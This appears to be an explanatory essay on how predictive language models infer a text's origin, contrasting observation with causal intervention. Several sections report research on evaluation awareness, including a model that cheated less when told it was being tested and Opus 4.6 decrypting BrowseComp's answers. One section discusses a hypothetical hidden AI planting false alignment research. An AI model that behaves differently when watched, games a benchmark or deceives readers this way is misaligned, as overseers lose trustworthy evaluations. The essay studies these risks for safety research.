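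The other way is to let the model recognise the prompt as a prompt and still continue it as if it were a genuine record. As with the false web addresses, whether this works depends on how training happens to generalise, though they consider it plausible. They also expected AI companies to solve the problem for commercial reasons, since a model that only continues its users' questions without answering them is of little use. Today's assistants do answer questions, but recognising a text as a prompt does not establish who wrote it or what they want from the model.

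#### Text written by a machine

The same ratio can lead a model to infer AI authorship, with "an AI wrote it" in place of "invented". Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a record of exceptionally strong chess. In 1990 the best explanation was two exceptional human players, but by 2022 it was almost certainly a computer. They expected the same shift in writing, because the prior probability that an AI wrote any given text rises as AI systems publish more, and high quality becomes stronger evidence of AI authorship as the systems improve. A prompt describing work better than people usually produce is therefore some evidence that an AI produced it.

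Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a short essay that GPT-3.5 wrote under the heading "The future of AI". After several paragraphs of generic commentary on jobs and society, the essay ended with a note that an AI writer had written it. When the researchers asked about the author straight after the heading, the model gave the name Sophia. The difference might mean that the model had inferred an AI author from the blandness of its own paragraphs, or that authorship notes at the end of articles tend to go with AI authors. Hubinger and colleagues add that this version of GPT-3.5 had been fine-tuned, which could have taught it to describe itself as an AI, and that they could not reproduce the samples later. The essay is only weak evidence about predictors in general.

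### Can models tell when somebody is testing them?

Research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that an input is part of a test, now provides much better evidence. Safety tests often describe invented situations, such as a job at a company that doesn't exist, so they are in effect counterfactual prompts. Because researchers know which inputs are tests, they can check whether a model correctly infers something about an input's origin that the input doesn't state.

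The simplest method is to ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked twelve models up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange served a real need or measured the model's performance. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They summarised the results with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The twelve models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the same company's older models.

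Asking whether a transcript is a test suggests that it is. Li and colleagues chose AUROC partly for this reason, since it depends only on how the transcripts are ranked, and the ranking stays the same if the question makes every transcript look somewhat more like a test. The ranking would change if the question raised suspicion mainly about ambiguous transcripts, and their method can't rule that out.

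They also found that models' judgments of whether a session is real depend partly on which model wrote the assistant's side. Six models each scored how much real coding sessions looked like real use. One of the same six had been the assistant in each session, and which one it was explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. All six judges thought the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 looked most like real use. Replacing up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect. So the judges were drawing on writing style, which is evidence of who wrote a transcript but not of whether it came from a test.

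#### When the task gives it away

The UK AI Security Institute has tried to find out which features of a test models notice. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) summarised jobs from logs of the institute's own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and had an AI simulate similar sessions. They then showed models one real and one simulated session and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

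The same simulator also produced sessions in which the model worked at an AI company and had an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Every model that Souly and colleagues compared judged these sessions more test-like than the real logs. Since the simulator was the same in both cases, the task most likely caused the difference. Souly and colleagues note that a model could reasonably suspect a test, because companies probably do not yet give models many jobs of that kind.

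As in the treasure example, an unusual situation is more likely to have been made up than to have happened naturally. Souly and colleagues also note that if such jobs became common in real use, models would suspect a test there too, so the test would still be a fair sample of their behaviour. But by Bayes' rule, that suspicion ought to fade once a model had learned how common the jobs were, because the prior would have changed even though the text had not.

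#### What models say unprompted

Models also mention the possibility of a test without being asked about it. In the sabotage study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it could reason in writing before answering. The figures for the preview of Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%.

These rates are a lower limit on what models recognise. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) quotes a comparison by the UK institute of two successive Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so anyone counting only those would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

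Donnelly and colleagues also counted remarks in the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, separating suspicion that somebody was testing the model from recognition that a question was an exam question. Then they fine-tuned a copy to print § in its answer whenever it took an input to be a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They ran the copy with and without a statement in the prompt that the interaction was an evaluation. The table shows some of the results as percentages of responses.

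| Prompts | Original: suspects a tester | Original: recognises an exam question | Copy: prints § | Copy: prints § when told it is a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.0 | 34.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 14.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 94.3 |
| SG-Bench (harmful requests in disguise) | 29.5 | 6.0 | 19.8 | 82.0 |
| AgentHarm (harmful multi-step tasks) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
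| WildChat (real users' chats) | 9.5 | 7.5 | 14.8 | 62.1 |

Exam questions evidently lead to inferences about the genre of the text, and harmful requests to inferences about the motives of the person behind it. The last row gives a baseline for the others: the original model suspected a tester in 9.5% of real conversations, more often than in several of the safety tests. Some of those suspicions may have been correct, because people do try to trick chatbots for fun. But a rate of 10% in a safety test means little if the rate in ordinary use is the same. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the two rates for a new model, Beam, and finds that it mentioned testing about as often in safety tests as in real use, except in a test of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards).

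Telling the copy that it was being tested raised the rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 94.3%, but this effect is harder to interpret. The model may treat a claim in its prompt as evidence about where the prompt came from, or it may have learned in fine-tuning to print § when the word "evaluation" appears.

#### Does the inference change what models do?

A LessWrong post by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a small but more natural experiment. On a task that offered an easy way to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. Peralice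 calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task and one sentence. The sentence might also have hinted that cheating was unwelcome, whatever the model inferred about the task's origin.

Anthropic's own measurements also suggest this, but they leave out the size of the effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the company had an AI investigator examine its models' internal activity during safety audits and rate the signs of test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness appeared to shape a definite choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticizes Anthropic for not reporting whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. This criticism is fair, and it also matters for the predictor account, which needs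 the inferred origin to change the continuation in a particular direction. A score for the presence of awareness does not show such a change.

Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes the clearest single case. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. In some runs, Opus 4.6 recognised the test it was taking and decrypted the answers. To do this, it had to identify the specific test, not just vaguely sense that the questions looked artificial.

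### Recognising a test or recognising its format?

Benchmarks tend to share numbered options, fixed templates and a neutral tone, while messages from real users are more rambling. A model might register this format without representing anything about testing. Devbunova (2026) tried to separate sensitivity to format from awareness of being tested in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*.

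The experiment used linear probes, simple formulas fitted to a network's internal activity to detect a yes-or-no property. Devbunova fitted a probe to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using standard benchmark questions as tests and real users' messages as non-tests. After another model rewrote real messages in benchmark format, the probe classed 94.5% of them as tests. It classed none of the conversational test items as tests. Rewriting the real messages in formal, academic language without the benchmark format had almost no effect, so the errors came from the layout.

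Next, Devbunova fitted a probe to all four combinations of purpose and format, so that format no longer predicted the answer. The probe's error on reformatted real messages fell to 7.2%, and it recognised every conversational test item. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) takes this to mean that the network contains a genuine signal about context.

That conclusion may be too strong. All the conversational test items came from one dataset, and one model did all the rewriting, so the probe could have learned to recognise that dataset and that model's style. Li and colleagues found an effect of authorship, which makes this a real possibility.

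However, an explanation based on format is partly compatible with back inference. Questions with four lettered options mostly come from tests, so a predictor that infers a text's origin should use the layout as evidence. A network that reacted only to the layout would count against back inference. The sabotage scenarios help test this possibility because they shared a format with the simulated everyday jobs, and models still told them apart from real use.

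Another possibility is that models pick up the habit in fine-tuning, where developers grade them on thousands of test-like tasks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) checked this with Olmo 3, whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. A probe separated tests from real chats even in the versions that had only learned to predict text, and did so better after fine-tuning. In each of six models from four families, the best layer gave an AUROC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such signals also grow steadily with model size.

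The Olmo result is the closest to the predictor account because those early versions are only predictors. But the tests and the chats also differed in format, so Devbunova's objection applies. The internal signal was also only weakly related to what models wrote. At least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness, and the correlation between the probe's score and the stated awareness stayed below 0.19. Similarly, when Donnelly and colleagues used the § symbol as the correct answer, they tried ten probes and two other ways of reading internal activity, and none reliably predicted when the symbol would appear.

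In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes a suggestion by Anthropic that the model may ask whether it is being tested simply as a way of spotting attempts at misuse. If so, it would do the same with real users, which fits the suspicions about WildChat. The model would still be inferring something about the person from the text, but "test" would loosely mean that the person is not being honest with it.

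The evidence therefore indicates that models extract information about an input's origin from its content and style, and that newer models do so more accurately. Nobody has shown that they weigh this information as Bayes' rule requires, and nearly all the measurements are of fine-tuned assistants.

### Cutting the event off from its causes

Adding the text to the causal graph of the chip factories shows which inferences an intervention would stop. Arrows run from war and earthquake to the loss of the factories, and from the loss to the text that reports it. Arrows also run from the writer's identity and purpose to the text.

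Intervening to impose the loss of the factories deletes the arrows from war and earthquake, so the model can no longer infer a war from the loss. The arrow from the writer to the text remains. A reader who knows the factories are gone will find a genuine report of the loss less surprising, but the date, layout and style of the page are still evidence about whether a reporter, a novelist, an AI or a tester wrote it. The model can therefore still infer that somebody made the story up.

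## What would change if the condition were imposed instead of observed?

Setting a variable from outside does not change the probability of its causes. This helps when the most likely cause is dangerous, but does harm when the user chose the condition because of what usually causes it.

### A hidden AI that can fake any result

Suppose a user prompts a predictor with the news that someone published a full solution to the alignment problem within the past year. People are very unlikely to find one so soon. Hubinger and colleagues fear that the predictor will give more weight to another explanation, that a malign AI is already secretly active and wrote the "solution" to manipulate its readers. They assume that such an AI could fake any observation. Even a predictor that isn't superintelligent could be dangerous here, because its best guess at what the AI would write could do harm.

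james.lucassen and evhub (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, suggest a motive. An AI that had secretly taken over might suspect that its world was only somebody's prediction. It could then plant false research there, in the hope that people in the real world would read it and use it.

For illustration, give such an AI a prior probability of 0.001 and suppose it would certainly produce the result. Without it, the result has a probability of 0.0001. Then

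P(AI | result) = 0.001 × 1 / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.91.

If somebody imposes the result, the arrow from the AI to the result disappears, along with the factor P(result | AI). Only the prior is left:

P(AI | do(result)) = P(AI) = 0.001.

As james.lucassen and evhub point out, observing a condition that would arise naturally with probability x multiplies the odds of a hidden AI by 1/x. In the example, this raises the odds from 1:999 to about 10:1. If x equals the AI's prior probability, the odds become about even, so any less likely condition makes the AI the more likely explanation.

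A stopping rule follows from this. If a user has a 10% chance of solving the problem without the predictor, or odds of 1 to 9, they should never condition on anything less likely than 0.001 × 1/9 ≈ 0.00011. Below that threshold, the chance of reading the AI's work would exceed the 90% chance of failing without the predictor. The result in the example is just below the threshold.

Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models*, commented on the post that a hidden AI might have to guess which condition the user will choose. If it guesses correctly with probability p, the odds go up by a factor of p/x instead of 1/x. A user who picked at random from ten equally unlikely conditions would lower the 0.91 to 0.5. In reply, james.lucassen said the user could do just as well without choosing at random, by conditioning on the weaker statement that one of the ten conditions holds. Jermyn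 agreed, and the advice became to use the least specific condition that serves the purpose.

Imposing the condition does not raise the odds of a hidden AI, however unlikely the condition is, but it doesn't lower them either. Hubinger and colleagues think the prior could be quite high by the time anyone has such a powerful predictor, and if it is 0.3, imposing the condition leaves it at 0.3. Even if the prior is only 0.001 per sample, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent samples comes from a world with a hidden AI is about 63%. If the prediction covers a long period, people in the predicted world could also build a dangerous AI later, and imposing the condition does not prevent this.

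### Evidence of a good author

Deleting the arrows into the result also removes the inference to good causes. Suppose the 0.0001 in the example is the chance that human researchers find a real solution. If we observe that everyone acclaims a solution, the probability is 0.91 for the AI and 0.09 for the researchers. If somebody imposes the acclaim, these probabilities fall to 0.001 and 0.0001. In nearly all the remaining cases, nobody has solved anything and the acclaimed paper is no better than usual. The intervention therefore makes both the AI and the human solution that the user was hoping for about 900 times less likely.

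Prompts often work because they are evidence of a better author. In another invented case, experts write 10% of the documents on a subject. They use a certain heading half the time, and other authors use it 1% of the time. Seeing the heading gives

P(expert | heading) = 0.10 × 0.5 / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85.

Imposing the heading is like adding it to a document picked at random, so the chance that an expert wrote the document stays at 0.10. If experts answer correctly 80% of the time and others 20%, the document's answer is correct with probability 0.71 when the user observes the heading and 0.26 when the user imposes it.

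The "ARC Technical Report" label, which led GPT-3.5 to write what looked like a full solution to alignment, may be a real example. Hubinger and colleagues report that each sample was their first attempt, with no selection. However, the sample with the label only announced a set of principles and strategies, without saying what they were. The label also did not seem to work on davinci, a base model trained only to predict text. That weakens the example, because the predictor account applies most directly to base models. But davinci tended to repeat itself at the setting they used, so its failure is also weak evidence.

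Alabdulmohsin and Steiner (2025), in *A Tale of Two Structures*, take the opposite view of what a prompt asks. In their causal model, a writer first settles on a context c, which then shapes both the opening of the text and the rest. They treat prompting as an intervention on the opening, so the right answer would come from the back-door adjustment formula, with the context as the confounder:

P(rest | do(opening)) = Σ_c P(c) × P(rest | opening, c).

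A language model learns the ordinary conditional distribution, which treats a prompt as an observation rather than an intervention. Suppose people talk only about the weather, 75% of the time, or fairy tales, 25% of the time, and half of the conversations that open with "It is a sunny day" are about the weather. A model that treats this opening as an observation continues with the weather half the time. If it treated the opening as an intervention, it would do so 75% of the time, because imposing the opening doesn't change how often people talk about each topic.

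Alabdulmohsin and Steiner suggest that this mismatch is one reason machine-written text differs statistically from human text. They generated more than 240,000 articles from prompts that gave more or less information about the context. More information didn't always bring the articles closer to human writing, and on one measure a summary worked less well than a list of keywords. But none of the models calculated the interventional distribution, so we can't tell from the experiment whether using it would have brought the articles closer.

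The interventional reading seems wrong as a general account of what users want. Someone who types "Once upon a time" wants a fairy tale, but the formula above would give them a conversation about the weather three times out of four. The formula also requires probabilities for how a conversation about the weather continues after "Once upon a time", and the data can't supply them if no such conversation exists.

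### Events without causes

Imposing an event in the world also differs from observing it. In the chip-factory example, only a war or an earthquake could destroy the factories. If somebody removes the factories, there is still a 97% chance that neither has happened. The predictor would have to describe a world in which the factories are gone for no reason, and its training data contains no record of such a world.

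An intervention stops the predictor from inferring a war from the loss of the factories, but it doesn't stop people in the predicted world from inferring one, because their beliefs are effects of the loss. A government that found its factories destroyed, with no earthquake and no declared enemy, might suspect a secret weapon and start the war that the user wanted to leave out.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar problem with improbable observations. If a company used a predictor to simulate interviews with a successful chief executive such as Bill Gates and followed his answers, the simulated Gates might work out that he was in a simulation. They also consider a world where people agree to ignore a predictor if a random number comes up a certain way. If the user conditions on that number, people in that world see something that would be very unlikely in reality but certain in a simulation,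 and they may start to act differently. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend conditions that would be plausible in the real world. An intervention would probably make the simulated people more suspicious than an observation would, because it supplies no cause for them to discover, while a predictor given an observation usually does.

Philosophers have a similar difficulty with counterfactuals. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, keeps the past unchanged until shortly before the imagined event, when a "small miracle" brings it about. Pearl replaces the miracle with surgery on the equations, which makes the calculation precise, but the event would look just as strange to someone inside the predicted world.

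One remedy is to intervene on an earlier event that people attribute to chance. If the user imposes an earthquake, the factories collapse for an ordinary reason and nobody is puzzled. But the earthquake has no causes in the graph, so imposing it gives the same answer as observing it, as with the coin toss in a randomised trial. The user could therefore get the same answer by describing the earthquake in an ordinary prompt.

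### What counts as a pause?

Unlike fixing a barometer needle at "low", imposing "AI research paused" is imprecise because the pause could come about in different ways. Governments might pause research by treaty, investors might withdraw their money, or a war might destroy the data centres, and each would affect the rest of the world differently. Pearl replied to critics of the obesity example that "do" means a minimal hypothetical change, but none of these changes is obviously the minimal one.

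Epidemiologists often face this problem. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) argues that an exposure has no single effect if it can come about through many "versions of treatment". *Mediation effects that emulate a target randomised trial* (2019) gives the example of improving people's mental health, where researchers could reach very different conclusions about the effects depending on how they did it. Even a familiar drug can be ambiguous, since patients may take insulin by pump or by injection, as *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) points out. If the method affects the outcome but the definition of the treatment doesn't specify the method, researchers are comparing different treatments under one label.

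For a pause, the calculation would be

P(Y | do(pause)) = Σ_k P(Y | do(version k)) × w(k),

where w(k) is the weight given to each version. Suppose safety research flourishes with probability 0.7 after a treaty, 0.3 after a funding crash and 0.05 after a war. The answer can then be anything from 0.05 to 0.7, and the word "pause" does not determine the weights.

Weighting each version by P(version | pause), its probability given that a pause has happened, requires back inference. With weights of 0.2 for the treaty, 0.5 for the crash and 0.3 for the war, the answer is about 0.3. If nothing else links the version to the outcome, that answer is exactly what the user would have got by observing the pause.

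The user can avoid this by being more specific. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) notes that redefining a treatment can, in theory, deal with hidden versions. For example, the user might impose a treaty that stops all training runs above a certain size for five years. The extra detail would make an observed treaty less likely and so raise the odds of a hidden AI, but it doesn't have this effect when the treaty is imposed. However, a more detailed intervention also departs further from the normal course of events, since diplomats would be bound by a treaty that none of them had negotiated.

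### The event, the report or the text

A user who wants to impose a condition also has to say which variable to set. The loss of the factories, a newspaper report of the loss, and the words on the page are different variables, and setting each one has different consequences.

| Variable that the user sets | What keeps its prior probability | What to expect next |
|---|---|---|
| The event: the factories are gone | War and earthquake | Real shortages, and people looking for an explanation |
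| The report: a newspaper says they are gone | War, earthquake and the state of the factories | Usually a denial, because the factories are still standing |
| The text: these words open the document | All of the above, and the writer's identity and purpose | Whatever a typical writer would put after these words |

The formula used by Alabdulmohsin and Steiner belongs in the bottom row, with the opening of the text as the variable. It prevents the user from inferring a war, but it discards the evidence that a journalist or an expert wrote the page. The top row keeps that evidence and is closer to what someone asking about a world without chip factories means.

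Setting the report could badly mislead a user, who might believe they had removed the factories when they had only created a false report about them.

### When the causes should change too

Sometimes people do want a counterfactual to change the past. Lewis discusses a story in which Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. It seems that if Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask so soon after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there must have been no quarrel, and Jack would be happy to help. This second argument backtracks, like the earlier inference from the barometer to the pressure. A predictor that has information about Jim's request and his pride, but not about the quarrel, will lean towards the second answer.

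Lewis wanted to explain why later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse. Elga argues in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence* that Lewis's explanation fails in many ordinary cases involving irreversible processes. Causal graphs do not rely on that explanation, because whoever draws the graph decides which way the arrows point.

von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, give the backtracking reading a precise form. If the laws and background conditions together determine everything that happens, then a different event requires a change in one or the other. An intervention changes the laws locally and keeps the background. Backtracking keeps the laws and changes the background, preferably by a small amount.

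Their example has three variables:

X = U_X, Y = X + U_Y, Z = X + Y + U_Z.

The background terms U_X, U_Y and U_Z are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. One could read X as an author's skill, Y as the quality of a document's first page and Z as the quality of its second, though the paper doesn't give the letters a meaning. Suppose X was 1, Y was 2 and Z was 2. Then U_X, U_Y and U_Z must have been 1, 1 and −1. What if Y had been 3?

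| Question | Average X (skill) | Average Z (second page) |
|---|---|---|
| Y is observed to be 3, and nothing else is known | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Somebody sets Y to 3, and nothing else is known | 0 | 3 |
| Y was 2 in the case above. What if somebody had set it to 3? | 1 | 3 |
| Y was 2 in the case above. What if it had come out as 3 in the ordinary way? | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The last row is the backtracking answer. It comes from what von Kügelgen and colleagues call the backtracking conditional, P_B(U* | U), which gives the probability of each alternative background U* given the actual background U. Here it assigns higher probability to backgrounds closer to the actual one. If r is the variance it allows in skill divided by the variance it allows in the first page's luck, the average skill becomes 1 + r/(1 + r). With r = 1, half of the improvement in the first page comes from skill and half from luck.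 As r approaches 0, average skill approaches 1 and the answer approaches the interventional counterfactual.

P_B could also be independent of the actual background. The calculation then reduces to ordinary conditioning, the top row of the table. So a prompt that specifies only that the first page is excellent gives a prediction about excellent first pages in general, rather than about a world close to the actual one. Any facts about this particular author have to come from the rest of the prompt or from training.

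Backtracking is a poor guide to what causes what. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows that if the closest world without Billy's throw is one where neither of them throws, then Billy's throw counts as a cause of the breakage. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that backtracking counterfactuals can be identical whether X causes Y, Y causes X or both have a common cause. They think the two kinds of counterfactual suit different tasks, and quote the philosopher James Woodward, who recommends backtracking for diagnosis and interventional counterfactuals for asking whether one thing causes another.

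### Which answer does the user want?

Most people seem to make this distinction without training. Experiments cited by von Kügelgen and colleagues found that people are more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined event, and mostly don't when asked about its effects. In *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, Gerstenberg (2024) likewise argues that people judge causes by imagining interventions in a mental model of the world.

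To decide whether a prompt's condition should be treated as an observation or an intervention, the user can imagine that a prankster brought it about, for reasons unconnected with its usual causes. The user wants an observation if the answer would then be useless, and an intervention if it would be at least as useful as before. If a prankster had typed an expert's heading onto a random document, the text under it would be worthless, so the user should want the predictor to observe the heading. But a user who asks what would happen if chip factories vanished wants to know the effects of their vanishing for no reason, so their loss should be an intervention.

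The test also applies to decisions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe an applicant who hears that earning $5,000 more would secure a loan. The applicant intends to earn more, so the forecast should treat the increase as an intervention and include its effects, such as higher savings. A bank that wants to know what its better-paid applicants are like should treat income as an observation.

A prompt can include both kinds of condition, so the user has to apply the test to each part separately. If a prompt asks for an expert's report from a world without chip factories, the predictor should calculate P(next text | heading, do(factories lost)). It should treat the heading as evidence about the author, without inferring from the loss of the factories that there was a war.

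The published solution to alignment is a harder case. By the prankster test it should be observed, since a solution is valuable only if capable researchers produced it. But observing it also makes the hidden AI likely. The user wants to observe the solution and impose the absence of the AI. In the original example, that leaves human success, with probability 0.0001, as the only explanation. But suppose there is also a 0.001 chance that experts would wrongly accept a flawed solution. With the AI ruled out, the probability that the solution is real is then only about 0.0001 / 0.0011, or 9%.

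## What goes wrong when a model takes its own output as evidence?

In the examples so far, the model conditioned on text that a user supplied. But a language model also conditions on its own output, because it writes one token at a time and uses each token to predict the ones that follow. If it treats its own tokens like the user's, it draws conclusions about the world from its own guesses. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*.

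### A prize, a frog and two boxes

In their smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. Engineers train a model on records of many such games, which list the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. Here θ is the box that holds the prize, a is the box that somebody opens, and o is what comes out.

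The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 0.5. When the expert opens box 1, the model infers that the prize is there and predicts a prize with certainty. This is correct, since the expert chose box 1 because the prize was there.

Now the model plays in the expert's place, and nobody tells it where the prize is.

1. It gives each box a probability of 0.5, so it picks one at random, say box 1.
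2. The pick joins the record. Conditioning on it gives P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1, because the expert only ever opened box 1 when the prize was in it.
3. The model predicts a prize with certainty.

Had it picked box 2, it would have been equally certain about box 2. The true chance is 0.5 either way. In the training records, the location of the prize is a confounder that affects both the choice and the contents of the chosen box. It has no effect on the model's random pick, so the pick is an intervention, and the back-door formula gives the right answer:

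P(prize | do(a = 1)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a = 1) × P(θ) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The difference is easiest to see in what the model should conclude about θ once the box is open. Leaving out the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, the two posteriors are

choice observed: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

choice imposed: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The second formula drops P(a | θ), the chance that the expert would have opened this box if the prize were in box θ, because a choice is strong evidence of the prize's location only if the expert made it, and the model's own choice is no evidence at all. The last term stays, so the model can still learn from the result of its choice. If the model opens box 1 and finds a frog, the second formula implies that the prize is in box 2. The first formula gives zero divided by zero, because no expert in the records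 ever found a frog.

### Five slot machines

The delusion ends as soon as the box opens if there is only one choice to make, but it can sustain itself over a series of choices. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a multi-armed bandit, here a row of five slot machines called arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but picks it with probability only 0.6, and picks each of the others with probability 0.1. The model is given these probabilities but not which arm is best.

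Suppose the model pulls arm 3, a poor arm, and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely if arm 3 is poor as if it is the best, so the odds that arm 3 is the best, rather than any particular rival, should fall to a third of what they were. But the expert pulls arm 3 six times as often when it is the best arm. A model that counts its own pull as evidence therefore multiplies the odds by both 6 and 1/3, which doubles them. After a win, it multiplies them by 18. Only pulling a different arm could lower the odds, and the model does this less often as they rise.

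Ortega and colleagues had the model play six runs of twenty rounds each. Its earlier picks counted as observations in three runs and as interventions in the other three. Arm 1 was always the best arm.

| Earlier picks | Picks of the best arm, rounds 1–10 | Picks of the best arm, rounds 11–20 | Most frequent arm overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, run 1 | 0 | 0 | Arm 3 (19 picks) |
| Observed, run 2 | 7 | 10 | Arm 1 (17 picks) |
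| Observed, run 3 | 1 | 0 | Arm 2 (14 picks) |
| Imposed, run 1 | 5 | 9 | Arm 1 (14 picks) |
| Imposed, run 2 | 0 | 8 | Arm 1 (8 picks) |
| Imposed, run 3 | 4 | 8 | Arm 1 (12 picks) |

The model settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs when its picks were treated as observations, but when they were treated as interventions, it tried several arms and found the best one every time.

Six runs can illustrate the problem but are too few to test it statistically. The long streaks are also odd. Even a model that was certain about the best arm would imitate the expert and pick that arm only 60% of the time, so nineteen picks out of twenty should almost never happen. The simulation may have used an expert who picks the best arm more often than the description says. The argument doesn't depend on the runs, though, because the doubling after a loss follows from the stated probabilities.

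### Who said what

In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's earlier words are interventions. Ortega and colleagues work through a case with four words, where the user supplies x₁ and x₃, the model supplies x₂, and the model must now predict x₄. Here θ stands for whatever the people who wrote the training text knew and the model doesn't. The right posterior mixes the two treatments:

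P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂).

The factor P(x₂ | θ, x₁) is gone, but x₂ still appears in the last term because the user's reply depends on what the model said.

They imagine a fast-food assistant that announces cheeseburgers, hears from the customer that the menu is tacos, agrees, and announces cheeseburgers again when the customer next asks. Some invented numbers show why a correction might fail. Let the menu be burgers or tacos with equal probability. The staff in the training data name the right dish 90% of the time, and customers who correct them are right 80% of the time. The model guesses burgers, and the customer says tacos. If the model counts both statements as evidence, the probability of tacos is

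0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31.

If it counts only the customer's, the probability is 0.80. The model's own random guess has outweighed somebody who could see the menu.

If the customer sends a photograph of the menu, which is right 99.9% of the time, the two answers become 0.991 and 0.999, and the delusion hardly matters. In general, the difference vanishes when the context already reveals the hidden variable, because treating the model's own words as evidence can't then change its estimate of that variable. Ortega and colleagues expect many practical tasks to be close to this, and the absurd conversations to come from vague or uninformative contexts.

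*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example closer to everyday use. A model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". The text it then continues names Maxwell as the author, and in the training data, people who named an author usually knew who it was. So the model writes more about Maxwell.

A model's own words are sometimes good evidence, however. Ortega and colleagues point out that if opening a box had decided where the prize went, imposing the choice would also have made the location certain. Similarly, when a model writes in a story that its hero is a widow, she is a widow, because the text determines the facts of the story. But the authorship of a real paper was settled before the model wrote anything. A model therefore has to distinguish its own words from other text, and also the facts its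 words create from the facts they only report.

### Asking for a good outcome

A related mistake occurs when a user prompts a predictor for a successful outcome. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Decision Transformer, a 2021 system that learns from recorded games to predict a player's next move, given the situation and the return, which is the total score still to come. To get good play, the user enters a high return and the system makes the moves it predicts.

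A return depends on luck as well as on the moves. Conditioning on a high return raises the probability the model assigns to good luck, but asking for a high return doesn't change the actual odds. Ortega and colleagues class this as self-delusion too, because choosing the goal is an action and the model treats it as evidence about the task.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed the effect in a game with three moves, which the players in the training data chose equally often. The safe move always earns 1. One of the two gambles earns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5, and the other gamble never earns exactly 1. Among the recorded games that earned 1, then, two-thirds used the safe move and one-third used the gamble. A model that conditions on a return of 1 copies those proportions, and earns on average

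2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17.

More data can't help, because the proportions are correct. In experiments, the Decision Transformer scored −0.02 at best on this game, where a score of 1 was possible. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, it won about 57% of the time, while a standard method that estimates the value of each move won 70%.

Their remedy, called ESPER, changes what the model is conditioned on. It sorts recorded games into groups so that a game's group reflects how the player behaved but not luck, and labels each game with its group's average return. The user then asks for a high average. ESPER scored 1.0 on the gambling game and 0.81 on 2048. Paster and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited data, a model of this kind reliably reaches a goal only if learning that the player reached it would not change the odds of the game's random events. This is the condition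 under which observation and intervention give the same answer, with luck as the confounder.

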